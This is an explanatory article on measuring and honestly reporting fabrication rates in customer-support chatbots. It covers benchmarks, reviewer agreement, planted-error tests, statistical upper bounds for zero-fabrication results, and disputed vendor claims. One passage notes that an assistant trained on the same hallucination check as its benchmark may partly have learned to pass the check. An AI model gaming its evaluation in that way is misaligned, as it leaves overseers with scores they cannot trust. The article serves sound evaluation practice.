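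| Share hallucinated | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, but the rate went up in two of the eight comparisons. Search helped models cite real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On research papers, GPT-5.2's share of faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, but 51.6% of its claims still attributed content to sources that didn't support it. A retailer's assistant can likewise find the right returns page and still misstate the policy.

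The rates themselves don't apply to a shop's chatbot, because the questions are deliberately hard and the models are about a year old and had no small set of approved documents to work from. The averages also mix two measures, since the programming results are shares of whole answers and the rest are shares of claims.

The results for later turns are more relevant. In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. When the subject was research papers, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer turned up again later. In programming, the rate fell, which the researchers attribute to the tasks narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function.

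The follow-up questions differed from the opening ones, so part of the increase may come from harder questions. The retailer can control for this by asking the same question twice, once as the opening message and once after ten messages about other furniture. Some of these conversations should include a planted error by the assistant, such as an offer of free collection, to test whether it corrects itself or goes on to arrange the collection.

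Search is also harder in long conversations, where a question may make sense only with the earlier messages, as "Can I return the second one?" does. In Rosenthal and colleagues' test, the best search found 39% of the relevant passages for such questions when it used only the last message, and 52% when a model first rewrote that message as a complete question.

Simulated customers can supply many such conversations cheaply. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers the same opening message and first reply from the assistant, then had each continue according to a private description of needs and habits. The retailer could use this method to compare a patient customer with one who keeps insisting on a refund. Deng and colleagues also checked that the simulated customers kept to their assigned facts. If one claims an employee made a promise that isn't in the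 test's records, reviewers can't tell what the right answer would have been.

### Reviewing the answers

Reviewers need carefully worded written rules. The instructions for the evaluators in *HalluDetect* define a hallucination as incorrect output that contradicts the context or factual data. A reviewer who took this literally would pass an invented founding date that no document contradicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) found that wording also affects language models used as judges. Most judges flagged many true additions when told to flag whatever a short reference answer didn't support. They mostly agreed better with people who had labeled the answers for factual errors when the instruction was to look for such errors. A company wants the stricter instruction, to flag anything unsupported, because it counts even a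 true statement as a fabrication if it has no source.

At least two people should label each answer separately, without knowing which system or version wrote it, because someone who spent months on the new version may judge it leniently. The retailer can mix answers from the old version, the new version and human staff, and remove anything that shows who or what wrote each one. Reviewers also need the approved sources as they stood when the assistant answered, along with the order and payment records.

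*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a study by employees of one of the vendors it tested, used three language models as judges and hid the products' names from them. The judges were unanimous on 98.9% of the answers. Usage limits left some answers with only two votes, and a designated judge broke the ties. Adding the missing votes later changed 12 verdicts, 10 of them in favor of that vendor's product. A retailer that lets one reviewer break every tie could tilt its results in the same way.

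The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Two people working independently on 300 of Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers reached 0.808, which is strong agreement.

When fabrications are rare, kappa can be low even though reviewers agree on most answers. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 answers and each flags 20, with 12 flagged by both. They agree on 98.4% of all answers, but chance alone would produce 96.1%, so kappa is only 0.59. Cho and colleagues use Gwet's AC1 instead for this reason. AC1 would be 0.98 here, even though the reviewers disagreed on 16 of the 28 answers that either of them flagged. The retailer should report those counts along with whichever statistic it chooses.

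A third person, ideally the owner of the relevant document, should then settle each dispute and add the decision to the rules. Leaving out disputed answers would remove the hardest cases. The agreement figure should be based on the labels assigned before any discussion, since nearly everyone agrees afterward.

### Planting fabrications to test the reviewers

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. To find out how much they miss, the retailer can have someone other than the reviewers insert a fabrication into some answers known to be correct, then mix these with the rest. For example, that person might change £45 to £35, remove the exception for made-to-order goods, or change "I've sent your request" to "I've refunded you". The reviewers know that some answers contain planted errors but not which ones.

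Cho and colleagues tested automatic checkers this way, with 404 sound conversations and 404 altered ones. In some of the altered ones, they made a small edit to the answer, changing a number, a financial term or a qualifying word, or inserting an invented detail. In others, they kept the answer and replaced its supporting passages with similar ones that lacked the needed fact.

| Checker | Planted errors found | Sound answers passed |
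|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | about 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | about 92% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | about 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | about 12% |

(The last column is calculated from the published precision.) Llama found the most errors because it flagged nearly everything, so the test also needs answers without errors.

The result also depends on the source of the planted errors. Cho and colleagues had two models make the edits. For edits meant to make an answer miss the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 0.93 on GPT-4o's edits but 0.68 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's subtler ones. The retailer should have several people plant errors and include real fabrications that the assistant produced during development.

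If the reviewers find 80 of 100 planted fabrications and 8 real ones, there are probably about 10 real ones in total, assuming they are as easy to spot as the planted ones. The retailer never sends the planted errors to customers and leaves them out when it calculates the assistant's fabrication rate.

### A final test on questions nobody has used

Once the team has seen the assistant fail a question, that question is no longer a fair test. Suppose the assistant invents a Sunday collection fee and the team adds a sentence about Sundays to the returns page. The assistant will pass the next time, but the retailer will learn little from that about questions nobody has tried. The same problem arises without deliberate coaching. If the team tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest fabrications, that prompt probably did best partly by luck with those particular questions.

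The retailer should therefore divide its questions into a development set and a final test set before work begins. The team can use the development set as often as it likes, but someone outside the team should withhold the final test set until the model, prompt, documents and thresholds are final. Rewordings of a question should go in the same set. If the assistant fails the final test and the team studies the errors, those questions move to the development set, and the retailer needs new ones for the next final test.

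The test software needs a trial run too. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports five faults in its test software that were found and fixed before the main test, including one that would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues trained their assistant using the same kind of hallucination check as the benchmark, so a better score may partly mean that the assistant learned to pass the check. The daily human reviews after launch are more independent evidence.

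Results from random samples and planned groups must stay separate, because only the random samples reflect what customers usually experience. The same assistant hallucinated in 19.7% of the selected hard cases but in fewer than 10% of live conversations. For serious business risks, the rates were 8.7% and below 0.05%, a difference of more than 170 times.

It's more useful to report the fabrication rates for random answers and planned questions separately than to average them. If the retailer finds 2 fabrications in 1,000 random answers and 40 in 400 answers to planned questions, the rates are 0.2% and 10%. The combined rate of 3% would change if someone simply wrote more planned questions. It also helps to list the planned results by group, because 40 fabrications spread evenly over eight groups need different fixes than 40 about fitters' qualifications.

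### After launch

A test result applies only to the version tested. The retailer should rerun the development questions after every change to the model, the prompt or a document, and run a new final test after major changes. A small change to one page can affect other answers, because the page may now displace a better one in the search results. Where the vendor allows it, the retailer should also lock the model version so that the model doesn't change without its knowledge.

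One correct answer after a fix doesn't prove that the fix worked. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, roughly 1% to 3% of outcomes changed when the researchers asked the same questions again with nothing altered. After a fix, the team should ask the question several times and in different words.

Răduță and colleagues propose two steps for introducing a change. First, the new version must beat the old one on a fixed set of questions by a statistically significant margin. It then handles a small share of live conversations, such as 10%, and the system automatically returns to the old version if quality falls. Customers in that 10% may act on what they read, so the new version needs the same checker and route to an employee as the old one.

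After launch, the company should review a random sample of conversations every week, using the same rules as in the test. Complaints alone give a distorted picture. A customer who was promised free collection will complain when the £45 charge arrives, but one who was wrongly told that she can't return her chair may just keep it. The company should also review conversations that customers complain about or the checker flags, but count those results separately.

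For every answer, the system should log the prompt, the model version, the passages it retrieved and their document versions, any records it fetched, and the checker's scores. The team can then tell whether the search missed the right page or the model didn't use it. Some products don't provide enough information for this. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* couldn't trace OpenAI's errors as it did those of the other systems, because OpenAI's responses didn't include comparable information about retrieval. A company should ask what a product lets it log before buying. It should also decide how long to keep logs that contain customers' personal details.

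When reviewers confirm a serious fabrication, the retailer should first stop the assistant from answering questions on that subject and send them to staff. Someone should then search the logs for other customers who received the same false claim. The search has to go by meaning, because a search for the exact words "free collection" would miss "we'll pick it up at no charge". A person also has to read the results.

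The retailer should contact those customers without waiting for complaints. The message should quote the false statement, give the correct fact and explain what the company will do for anyone who relied on it. For the collection promise, the simplest remedy is to honor it for everyone who booked before the correction. If the false statement was about how much weight a bunk bed can hold, the retailer should phone customers the same day.

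## What a result of zero fabrications proves

Suppose the furniture retailer's final test covers 1,000 randomly chosen answers and the reviewers find no fabrications. The assistant could still invent facts, but the retailer can calculate how often that might happen. Drug trials that find no side effects raise the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarizing such trials, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

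### The highest rate that a clean test allows

If a share p of all answers contains a fabrication, a random answer is sound with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 answers, this gives 0.30%. When p is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or no complications.

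| Answers checked, all sound | Upper bound | Fabrications this allows in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A company that sends a million answers a year could therefore pass a test of 1,000 answers and still send about 3,000 fabrications a year. To show that fewer than one answer in 100,000 contains a fabrication, it would need to check about 300,000 answers and find no fabrications. If two people each spent two minutes on every answer, the review would take 20,000 hours.

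The bound doesn't show where below 0.30% the true rate lies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds out of caution can backfire in later calculations. For example, a retailer might compare an assistant that passed 1,000 tests with one that passed 100. If the retailer treated 0.30% and 2.95% as their fabrication rates, it would reject the second assistant because its test was shorter.

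The probability that the rate is below 0.30% also depends on what the retailer knew before the test, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change someone's mind. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 clean results multiply the odds that it is 0.1% by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

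Statistical software can give a different upper limit for the same test. The usual 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, but a rate can't be below zero, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *the meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero* explains. For 1,000 clean answers, that limit is 0.37%. Using the common formula for the standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of answers, is a worse mistake, because it gives zero whenever r is zero, even after a test of ten answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against formulas of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

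The assistant must give 2,995 answers without a fabrication to show that it meets the retailer's limit of one in 1,000. It must give 29,956 to show that it meets the limit of one in 10,000 for answers about money, safety, credentials and legal rights. Even a good assistant can fail such a test. One that fabricates in one of 5,000 answers, a fifth of the general limit, has a 45% chance of fabricating at least once in 2,995 answers.

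A larger test can allow for one or two fabrications. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses an exact bound that works for any number of fabrications. The bound is the highest fabrication rate at which a test would still have a 5% chance of finding that number or fewer. Two fabrications in 1,000 answers give a bound of 0.63%. If the retailer checks about 4,750 answers and allows one fabrication, it can still show a rate below 0.1%, and the good assistant's chance of passing rises to 75%.

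The retailer can't avoid these large numbers by testing the model and the checker separately and multiplying their failure rates, because both may fail on the same questions. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), when a system fails only if all its components fail, testing them separately gains nothing if those failures can depend on each other in any way. The retailer should test the whole system's answers.

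### Asking the same questions again

The table assumes that the answers are independent. A vendor might instead ask 100 questions ten times each and report 1,000 clean answers. An assistant that gets a question right once will probably get it right again, so a repeat adds less information than a new question. The design effect measures the loss:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same question. ρ is 0 if two such runs are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they always have the same result. With ten runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 answers then count as about 182 independent answers, and the upper bound rises from 0.30% to 1.6%. More runs would hardly lower the bound, because at this correlation 100 questions count as at most 200 independent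 answers, however many times each is run.

Correlations this high occur in practice. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge the same answers from other models ten times each. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A support assistant's answers may vary more or less than these judgments did. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, reports that counting every run separately would have treated 225 questions as 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

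As Kaur points out, the design effect is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which gives each question its own fabrication rate, is more accurate, and for the vendor's 100 questions it gives a bound of about 1.0% instead of 1.6%. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no fabrications because every answer had the same result. Without a reliable figure from earlier tests, the retailer should count the 100 questions as only 100 answers, which gives a bound of 2.95%.

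Different questions can also depend on one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Three hundred questions about the retailer's returns page have the same problem, since one badly split passage could spoil many answers. Kaur also counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each message is adapted to the last reply.

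Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts when it tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, and its report listed problems with 4 of the prompts. Kaur notes that readers can calculate the share of prompts that caused problems, but not the share of responses, which is what users receive.

The retailer can avoid most of this after launch by drawing single answers at random from its logs. If many customers ask the same question, the sample will reflect that. If reviewers instead draw 400 whole conversations and check all 1,000 answers in them, they should use 400 as the sample size, not 1,000. Finding no fabrications then shows that fewer than 0.75% of conversations contain one.

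### Fabrications that the checker missed

So far, the bounds assume that the reviewers would have noticed every fabrication. Suppose an automatic checker did the review and its sensitivity s is 60%, so it misses four fabrications in ten. It flags an answer with probability p · s, and the bound becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

If an automated checker catches 60% of fabrications and flags none in 1,000 answers, the 95% upper limit on the fabrication rate is 0.50%. That is the 0.30% limit for a checker that misses nothing, divided by 0.6. For human reviewers who catch 80% of fabrications and find none in 1,000 answers, the limit is 0.37%.

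A checker's sensitivity, the share of fabrications it catches, is also an estimate. If a checker catches all 50 fabrications planted to test it, the bound for zero failures applies to its misses, and we can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above 0.05^(1/50), or about 94%. To show a sensitivity above 99% with the same confidence, it would have to catch all of 299 planted fabrications.

Suppose the 60% came from a checker that caught 30 of 50 planted fabrications. The flag rate and the checker's sensitivity are then both uncertain. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the retailer can allow 2.5% for each. The upper limit on the flag rate is then 0.37%, and the sensitivity could be as low as 45%, so the upper bound on the fabrication rate is 0.37% / 0.45, or about 0.8%. That is more than two and a half times the figure in the table, and it still holds only if real fabrications are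 as easy to catch as planted ones.

A checker that flags nothing may be broken. Even with a specificity of 99%, it should raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 sound answers, and the chance of it raising none is about one in 23,000. If it raises none, either its specificity is much higher than 99%, it wasn't working, or someone removed the flagged answers before counting.

### Correcting a rate that isn't zero

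Most checkers will flag something, and the share they flag is not the fabrication rate. It includes false alarms and leaves out misses. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, adjusts for both:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the checker flags 2% of answers and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the estimated fabrication rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 13 would contain fabrications. The checker would catch about 10 of those, miss about 3, and wrongly flag about 10 accurate answers.

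When fabrications are rare, the estimate of their true rate depends heavily on the specificity. A specificity of 99.5% would give a true rate of 1.9%, 98.5% would give 0.6%, and 98% would give zero. Below 98%, the formula gives a negative rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that judge other models' answers, and gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. If the retailer in the example above had measured its checker on 100 fabricated and 1,000 sound answers and then used it on 1,000 new ones, the paper's formula would give an interval from 0% to about 2.8% for the fabrication rate. That range is too wide to distinguish an excellent assistant from a poor one, even after the retailer has labeled 1,100 answers.

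The company would do better to have people read the 20 flagged answers. If they confirm ten fabrications, the other ten are false alarms and can be excluded. Dividing ten by the sensitivity of 0.8 then gives an estimate of 12.5 fabrications, and the only remaining uncertainty is how many were missed.

### Combining a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a language model's verdicts on many answers and people's verdicts on a few. The people's sample shows how far off the model is on average, and the method subtracts that error:

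estimate = share flagged in all answers − (share flagged − share fabricated) in the labeled sample

Suppose a judge flags 2.0% of 20,000 answers as fabrications. People label a random 1,000 of the 20,000 and find 11 fabrications, while the judge flagged 19 in the same sample. The judge's rate in the sample is 0.8 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 20,000 answers is 1.2%.

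Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less useful.

However, PPI requires the labeled answers to be a random sample of the real ones. Lee and colleagues showed that it gives biased results when the labeled set has a different share of errors from the answers under test. Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased as long as the judge misses fabrications and wrongly flags correct answers at the same rates in both sets. A retailer can therefore use PPI if its staff labeled random answers from the logs, but it needs Rogan-Gladen if it measured its judge on a set where half the answers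 were planted fabrications.

Researchers often skip the correction if a judge agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026) tested this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* by simulating comparisons between systems with no real difference. When judges gave scores on a scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement, on several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. A small consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can look like a real difference once the sample is large.

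The judge's contribution also shrinks as fabrications become rarer. Arawjo uses a formula for how many human labels a judge is worth,

gain = 1 / (1 − r² · (1 − labeled/total))

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the checker with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, r² is 0.40 when 1.3% of answers contain a fabrication. With 1,000 labels and 20,000 answers in total, the human labels are worth about 1,600. If the assistant improves to 0.1%, r² falls to 0.06, and the same labels are worth about 1,060. Nearly every flag is then a false alarm. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile from an r² of 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2.

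Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the retailer's actual question, which is whether the rate is below a limit. They convert the limit on fabrications into a limit on flags:

flag limit = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × fabrication limit

With the same checker and a limit of 0.1%, an assistant exactly at the limit would have 1.079% of its answers flagged. An assistant with no fabrications would have 1.0% flagged, so the test has to detect a difference of 0.079 percentage points. By the paper's formula, people would have to label about 43,000 sound answers to measure the false alarm rate precisely enough to give an assistant with no fabrications a 50% chance of passing. If people reviewed the assistant's answers directly, they would need only 2,995. The method suits looser limits, such as the 25% in one of the paper's main examples.

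A judge's error rates can also change when the assistant it grades changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the same judge on two models' answers to biology questions. It measured sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The result was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on one of them produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model. The retailer should measure its checker's error rates again for each new version of the assistant.

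People still have to do most of the final count when the limit is one in 1,000. A language model can help by flagging suspicious answers for them, provided they also review a random sample of the rest.

### Stopping early and choosing the best run

The bounds also assume that the retailer chose the size of the test in advance. To show a fabrication rate below 1%, it needs 299 answers with no fabrications, 473 with one or 628 with two. It might start with 299 answers and, if the test fails, extend it to 473 and then to 628, stopping as soon as it passes. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a single test of any of these sizes has at most a 5% chance of passing. Extending the test this way raises the chance to 9%, and every further extension adds to it.

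The retailer can still check the results more than once if it plans the checks in advance. With three checks, it can divide the 5% chance of error among them and require stronger evidence at each. Kaur recommends publishing the sampling method and the decision criteria before testing starts. The team can stop early at any point if the assistant fails.

A clean result proves less if the vendor repeated the whole test until it got one. An assistant with a true fabrication rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of giving 300 answers with no fabrications. Over ten attempts with new questions, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. A vendor that reported only that attempt would claim a 95% upper bound of 0.99%, which is below the true rate. A 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error, and dividing that 5% among the ten attempts raises the bound to 1.75%, which holds even for the best attempt.

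The same correction applies when a team tests ten versions of the assistant and keeps the one with no fabrications. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, adjusts for every comparison it has run, so users can't correct for only those they want to report. The retailer can also solve the problem by running the final test, with its unused questions, once on the chosen version and accepting the result.

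### From test questions to real customers

A bound on the fabrication rate applies only to the pool of questions the test sampled. Kaur describes a hypothetical assistant that fails on only one kind of question, which is almost absent from the test but makes up most of what customers ask. The test could find no fabrications, however large it was, while most customers got false answers.

Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This was partly intentional, because their designers wanted to imitate attacks. But the difference shows why results on such prompts can't replace a rate measured among ordinary users.

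To estimate an overall rate from a test that includes planned questions, the retailer has to weight each group by its share of real traffic. Suppose the assistant fabricates in 10% of answers to difficult questions, such as those with false premises, and 0.1% of all others. If the difficult questions make up 2% of real traffic, the overall rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

Clean results also need to be weighted by how often customers ask each kind of question. Suppose a retailer finds no fabrications in 1,000 answers to ordinary questions and 100 answers to questions with false premises. The 100 clean answers still allow a fabrication rate of up to 2.95% in the second group. If a fifth of real questions contain a false premise, that group alone could put fabrications in 0.59% of all answers, which is above the 0.27% bound the retailer would get by pooling all 1,100 answers. The retailer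 can estimate each group's share by sorting a random sample of customers' questions. The calculation also assumes that the planned questions are like the real ones in their group, and the retailer can't check that with a formula.

The rate of serious fabrications needs its own upper bound. Even a test of 3,000 random answers would include only about six on fitters' qualifications, and six clean answers are compatible with a fabrication rate of 39% on that subject. Drug regulation has a similar practice, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can also provide bounds for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age.

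Testing a rare subject separately can save a lot of work. Suppose the limit is one serious fabrication in 10,000 answers, and 1% of answers are about safety. The limit then allows a fabrication in 1% of safety answers, and 299 clean safety answers are enough to show that the rate is below that. Separate testing saves much less work for money, which comes up in most conversations at a furniture shop. If 60% of answers concern money, the retailer needs about 18,000 clean ones. The retailer also has to sort answers by what they contain, not by what the customer asked, because a reply about cleaning velvet can end with an invented refund.

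### When the result expires

The bound applies only to the version tested, so it no longer holds once the retailer changes the model, the prompt or a document. It also stops holding when customers' questions change, for instance when a summer sale brings many questions about discounts, which the test hardly covered. If the change was small, the earlier result may still be a reason for optimism, but the retailer needs new tests to claim 95% confidence again.

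Even if nothing changes after the test, customers will ask far more questions than any test includes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behavior developers never saw may become prominent when a model is used on a large scale. A fabrication that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 3,000 answers, but it will occur about 100 times in a million.

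The weekly random checks after launch can renew the bound. If each check covers 58 answers and none finds a fabrication, the retailer will have about 3,000 clean answers after a year. If the assistant sends a similar number of answers each week, this shows that fewer than 0.1% of the year's answers contained a fabrication, even if the retailer changed the assistant during the year. The bound for any single week is much looser. If an update caused fabrications in 5% of answers, that week's check would have a one in 20 chance of finding none, and a fault affecting 1% of answers would usually go unnoticed.

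## Reporting the result, and judging claims of zero

Suppose reviewers check a month of answers from the furniture retailer's assistant and find no fabrications, and the marketing department wants to put "zero hallucinations" on the website. The reviewers know only that they found none in the answers they read. The slogan covers every answer the assistant gives, and customers can't tell from it how many answers the retailer checked, or whether it checked any.

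### One sentence and a table

The retailer could publish this instead:

"In October 2026, reviewers checked 4,680 randomly chosen answers from our assistant and found no invented claims about our company. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of that month's answers contained one."

A short table can supply the rest.

| What to state | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of a fabrication | Any claim about the company, its people, products, terms or actions that no approved source or system record supported at the time |
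| What the rate is a share of | Answers sent to customers |
| Number and origin of questions | 6,000, drawn at random from all those customers asked in October 2026 |
| Coverage | 4,680 answered (78%), 1,320 declined |
| Who judged, and how accurately | Two people checked each answer separately; together they caught 92 of 100 planted fabrications |
| Fabrications found | 0 |
| Upper bound | 0.09% of answers, allowing for fabrications the reviewers missed |
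| Serious cases | 0 found; in the 47 answers about safety, the rate could still be as high as 9% |
| Version | 3.2, with the same model, prompt and documents all month |
| Who paid | The retailer, which also employs the reviewers |

If the reviewers caught every fabrication, the upper bound would be 0.06%. It rises to 0.09% because they missed 8 of the 100 planted fabrications and might do somewhat worse on real ones. At two minutes per answer, each reviewer spent 156 hours on the check.

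The retailer's own requirement also allows a fabrication about money, safety, credentials or legal rights in at most 1 of 10,000 answers. A sample of 4,680 is much too small to prove that the chatbot meets this requirement, and the retailer has to say so. Otherwise, readers could assume that the good overall result covers these most dangerous errors too.

If the reviewers had found one fabrication, the bound would have been 0.14%, and the retailer would have had to write "found one" and drop the phrase "fewer than 1 in 1,000". The retailer could then fix the fault and test a new sample, but it should publish the results of both tests.

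A buyer can judge a vendor's claim by asking for the same entries. The buyer needs the number of checked answers to calculate a bound, and the coverage to tell a reliable assistant from one that declines most questions. A test the vendor paid for may still have been done well, but the buyer should ask how many other tests the vendor ran. Few published claims include all of these entries, and the claims below vary widely in how much they leave out.

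### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for the staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it also advertised a "critical" rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same number as a percentage.

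In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. In a press release, his office alleged that the company had made false and misleading statements about accuracy and safety. It described the advertised figures as "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

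Pieces agreed to explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers and users how to use the products and what harm they could cause. According to the state's account of the agreement, hospital staff must also understand how far to rely on the summaries. The state did not fine Pieces. The agreement, formally an "assurance of voluntary compliance", runs for five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

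Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that the company also disputed the state's account of the agreement. According to Pieces, the agreement does not mention safety and deals only with how the company reports hallucination rates on a severity scale. The company said this scale had taken several years to build and that the industry had no common one.

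The dispute doesn't reveal the true rate. The state's press release includes no measurement of its own, and the company's reply doesn't say how many summaries were checked. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had enough summaries for such a check, since it had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million. At the advertised limit of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those would have contained a severe hallucination.

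The advertised rate also depends on what the company counts as "severe". If it classifies an invented allergy as severe and an invented dose as moderate, only the allergy counts toward the rate. Reclassifying the dose as severe would raise the rate even though the summaries stayed the same. Pieces reasonably noted that no industry-wide scale existed, so hospitals needed to see the one it used. A company that reports serious fabrications separately, as the furniture retailer should, therefore has to publish its definition of "serious" and the rate for all fabrications alongside that figure.

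### Zero hallucinations in 180,000 answers

CustomGPT.ai, which sells chatbots that answer from a company's own documents, advertises a "0% Hallucination Rate" on its page *Customer Results*. The page doesn't define a hallucination or mention how many answers anyone checked, who checked them or when.

One of the customers on that page is BQE Software, which makes business software for architects and engineers. The vendor's account, *How BQE Software Achieved an 86% AI Resolution Rate*, reports that the chatbots have answered more than 180,000 support questions. A separate answer further down the account describes the chatbots as working from verified documents "with zero hallucinations". Ijaz (2026) combined the two statements in an article recommending the product, crediting BQE with "zero hallucinations across 180,000 support questions". The article refers readers to the vendor's account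 for details, but that account gives neither the number of answers checked nor the method used to check them.

If reviewers had read all 180,000 answers and missed nothing, the fabrication rate would be extraordinarily low, below about 1 in 60,000. But if two reviewers each spent two minutes on every answer, the review would take 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work for one person. A company that had done this would presumably mention it. In the quotation from BQE's documentation manager, she or he praises the chatbot for handling more questions and reducing pressure on the support team, but doesn't mention hallucinations.

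A claim of zero invented facts may mean only that nobody reported one. The 86% resolution rate wouldn't reveal any either, because it counts questions that the chatbot resolved without passing the customer to a person, including those where the customer believed an invented instruction and left satisfied.

Other figures that CustomGPT.ai publishes are hard to reconcile with 0%. Its page *The #1 Anti-Hallucination Technology in the AI industry* compares its product with OpenAI's Assistants software on 945 questions from nine datasets. An answer passed only if it was entirely consistent with the supplied text. CustomGPT.ai's product failed on 457 questions, or 48%, and OpenAI's failed on 513, or 54%. The vendor presents this as a hallucination rate about 10 percent lower than OpenAI's, which is correct in relative terms. In the later study that its chief executive co-wrote, the product answered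 9 of 54 questions that its documents didn't cover.

These tests don't show that BQE's chatbots often invent things, and the true rate could be very low. The 945 questions covered many subjects, while BQE's chatbots deal with one company's software and have well-kept documents. A strict pass-or-fail measure also makes any system look worse than a count of individual claims would. But CustomGPT.ai publishes no figures from checking BQE's answers, and its own tests rule out a 0% rate for the product in general.

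The vendor suggests that customers test the chatbot themselves by asking something outside the company's documents, such as "Why did the chicken cross the road?" Models easily decline such questions, so BQE would learn more by asking about a billing feature that its software doesn't have.

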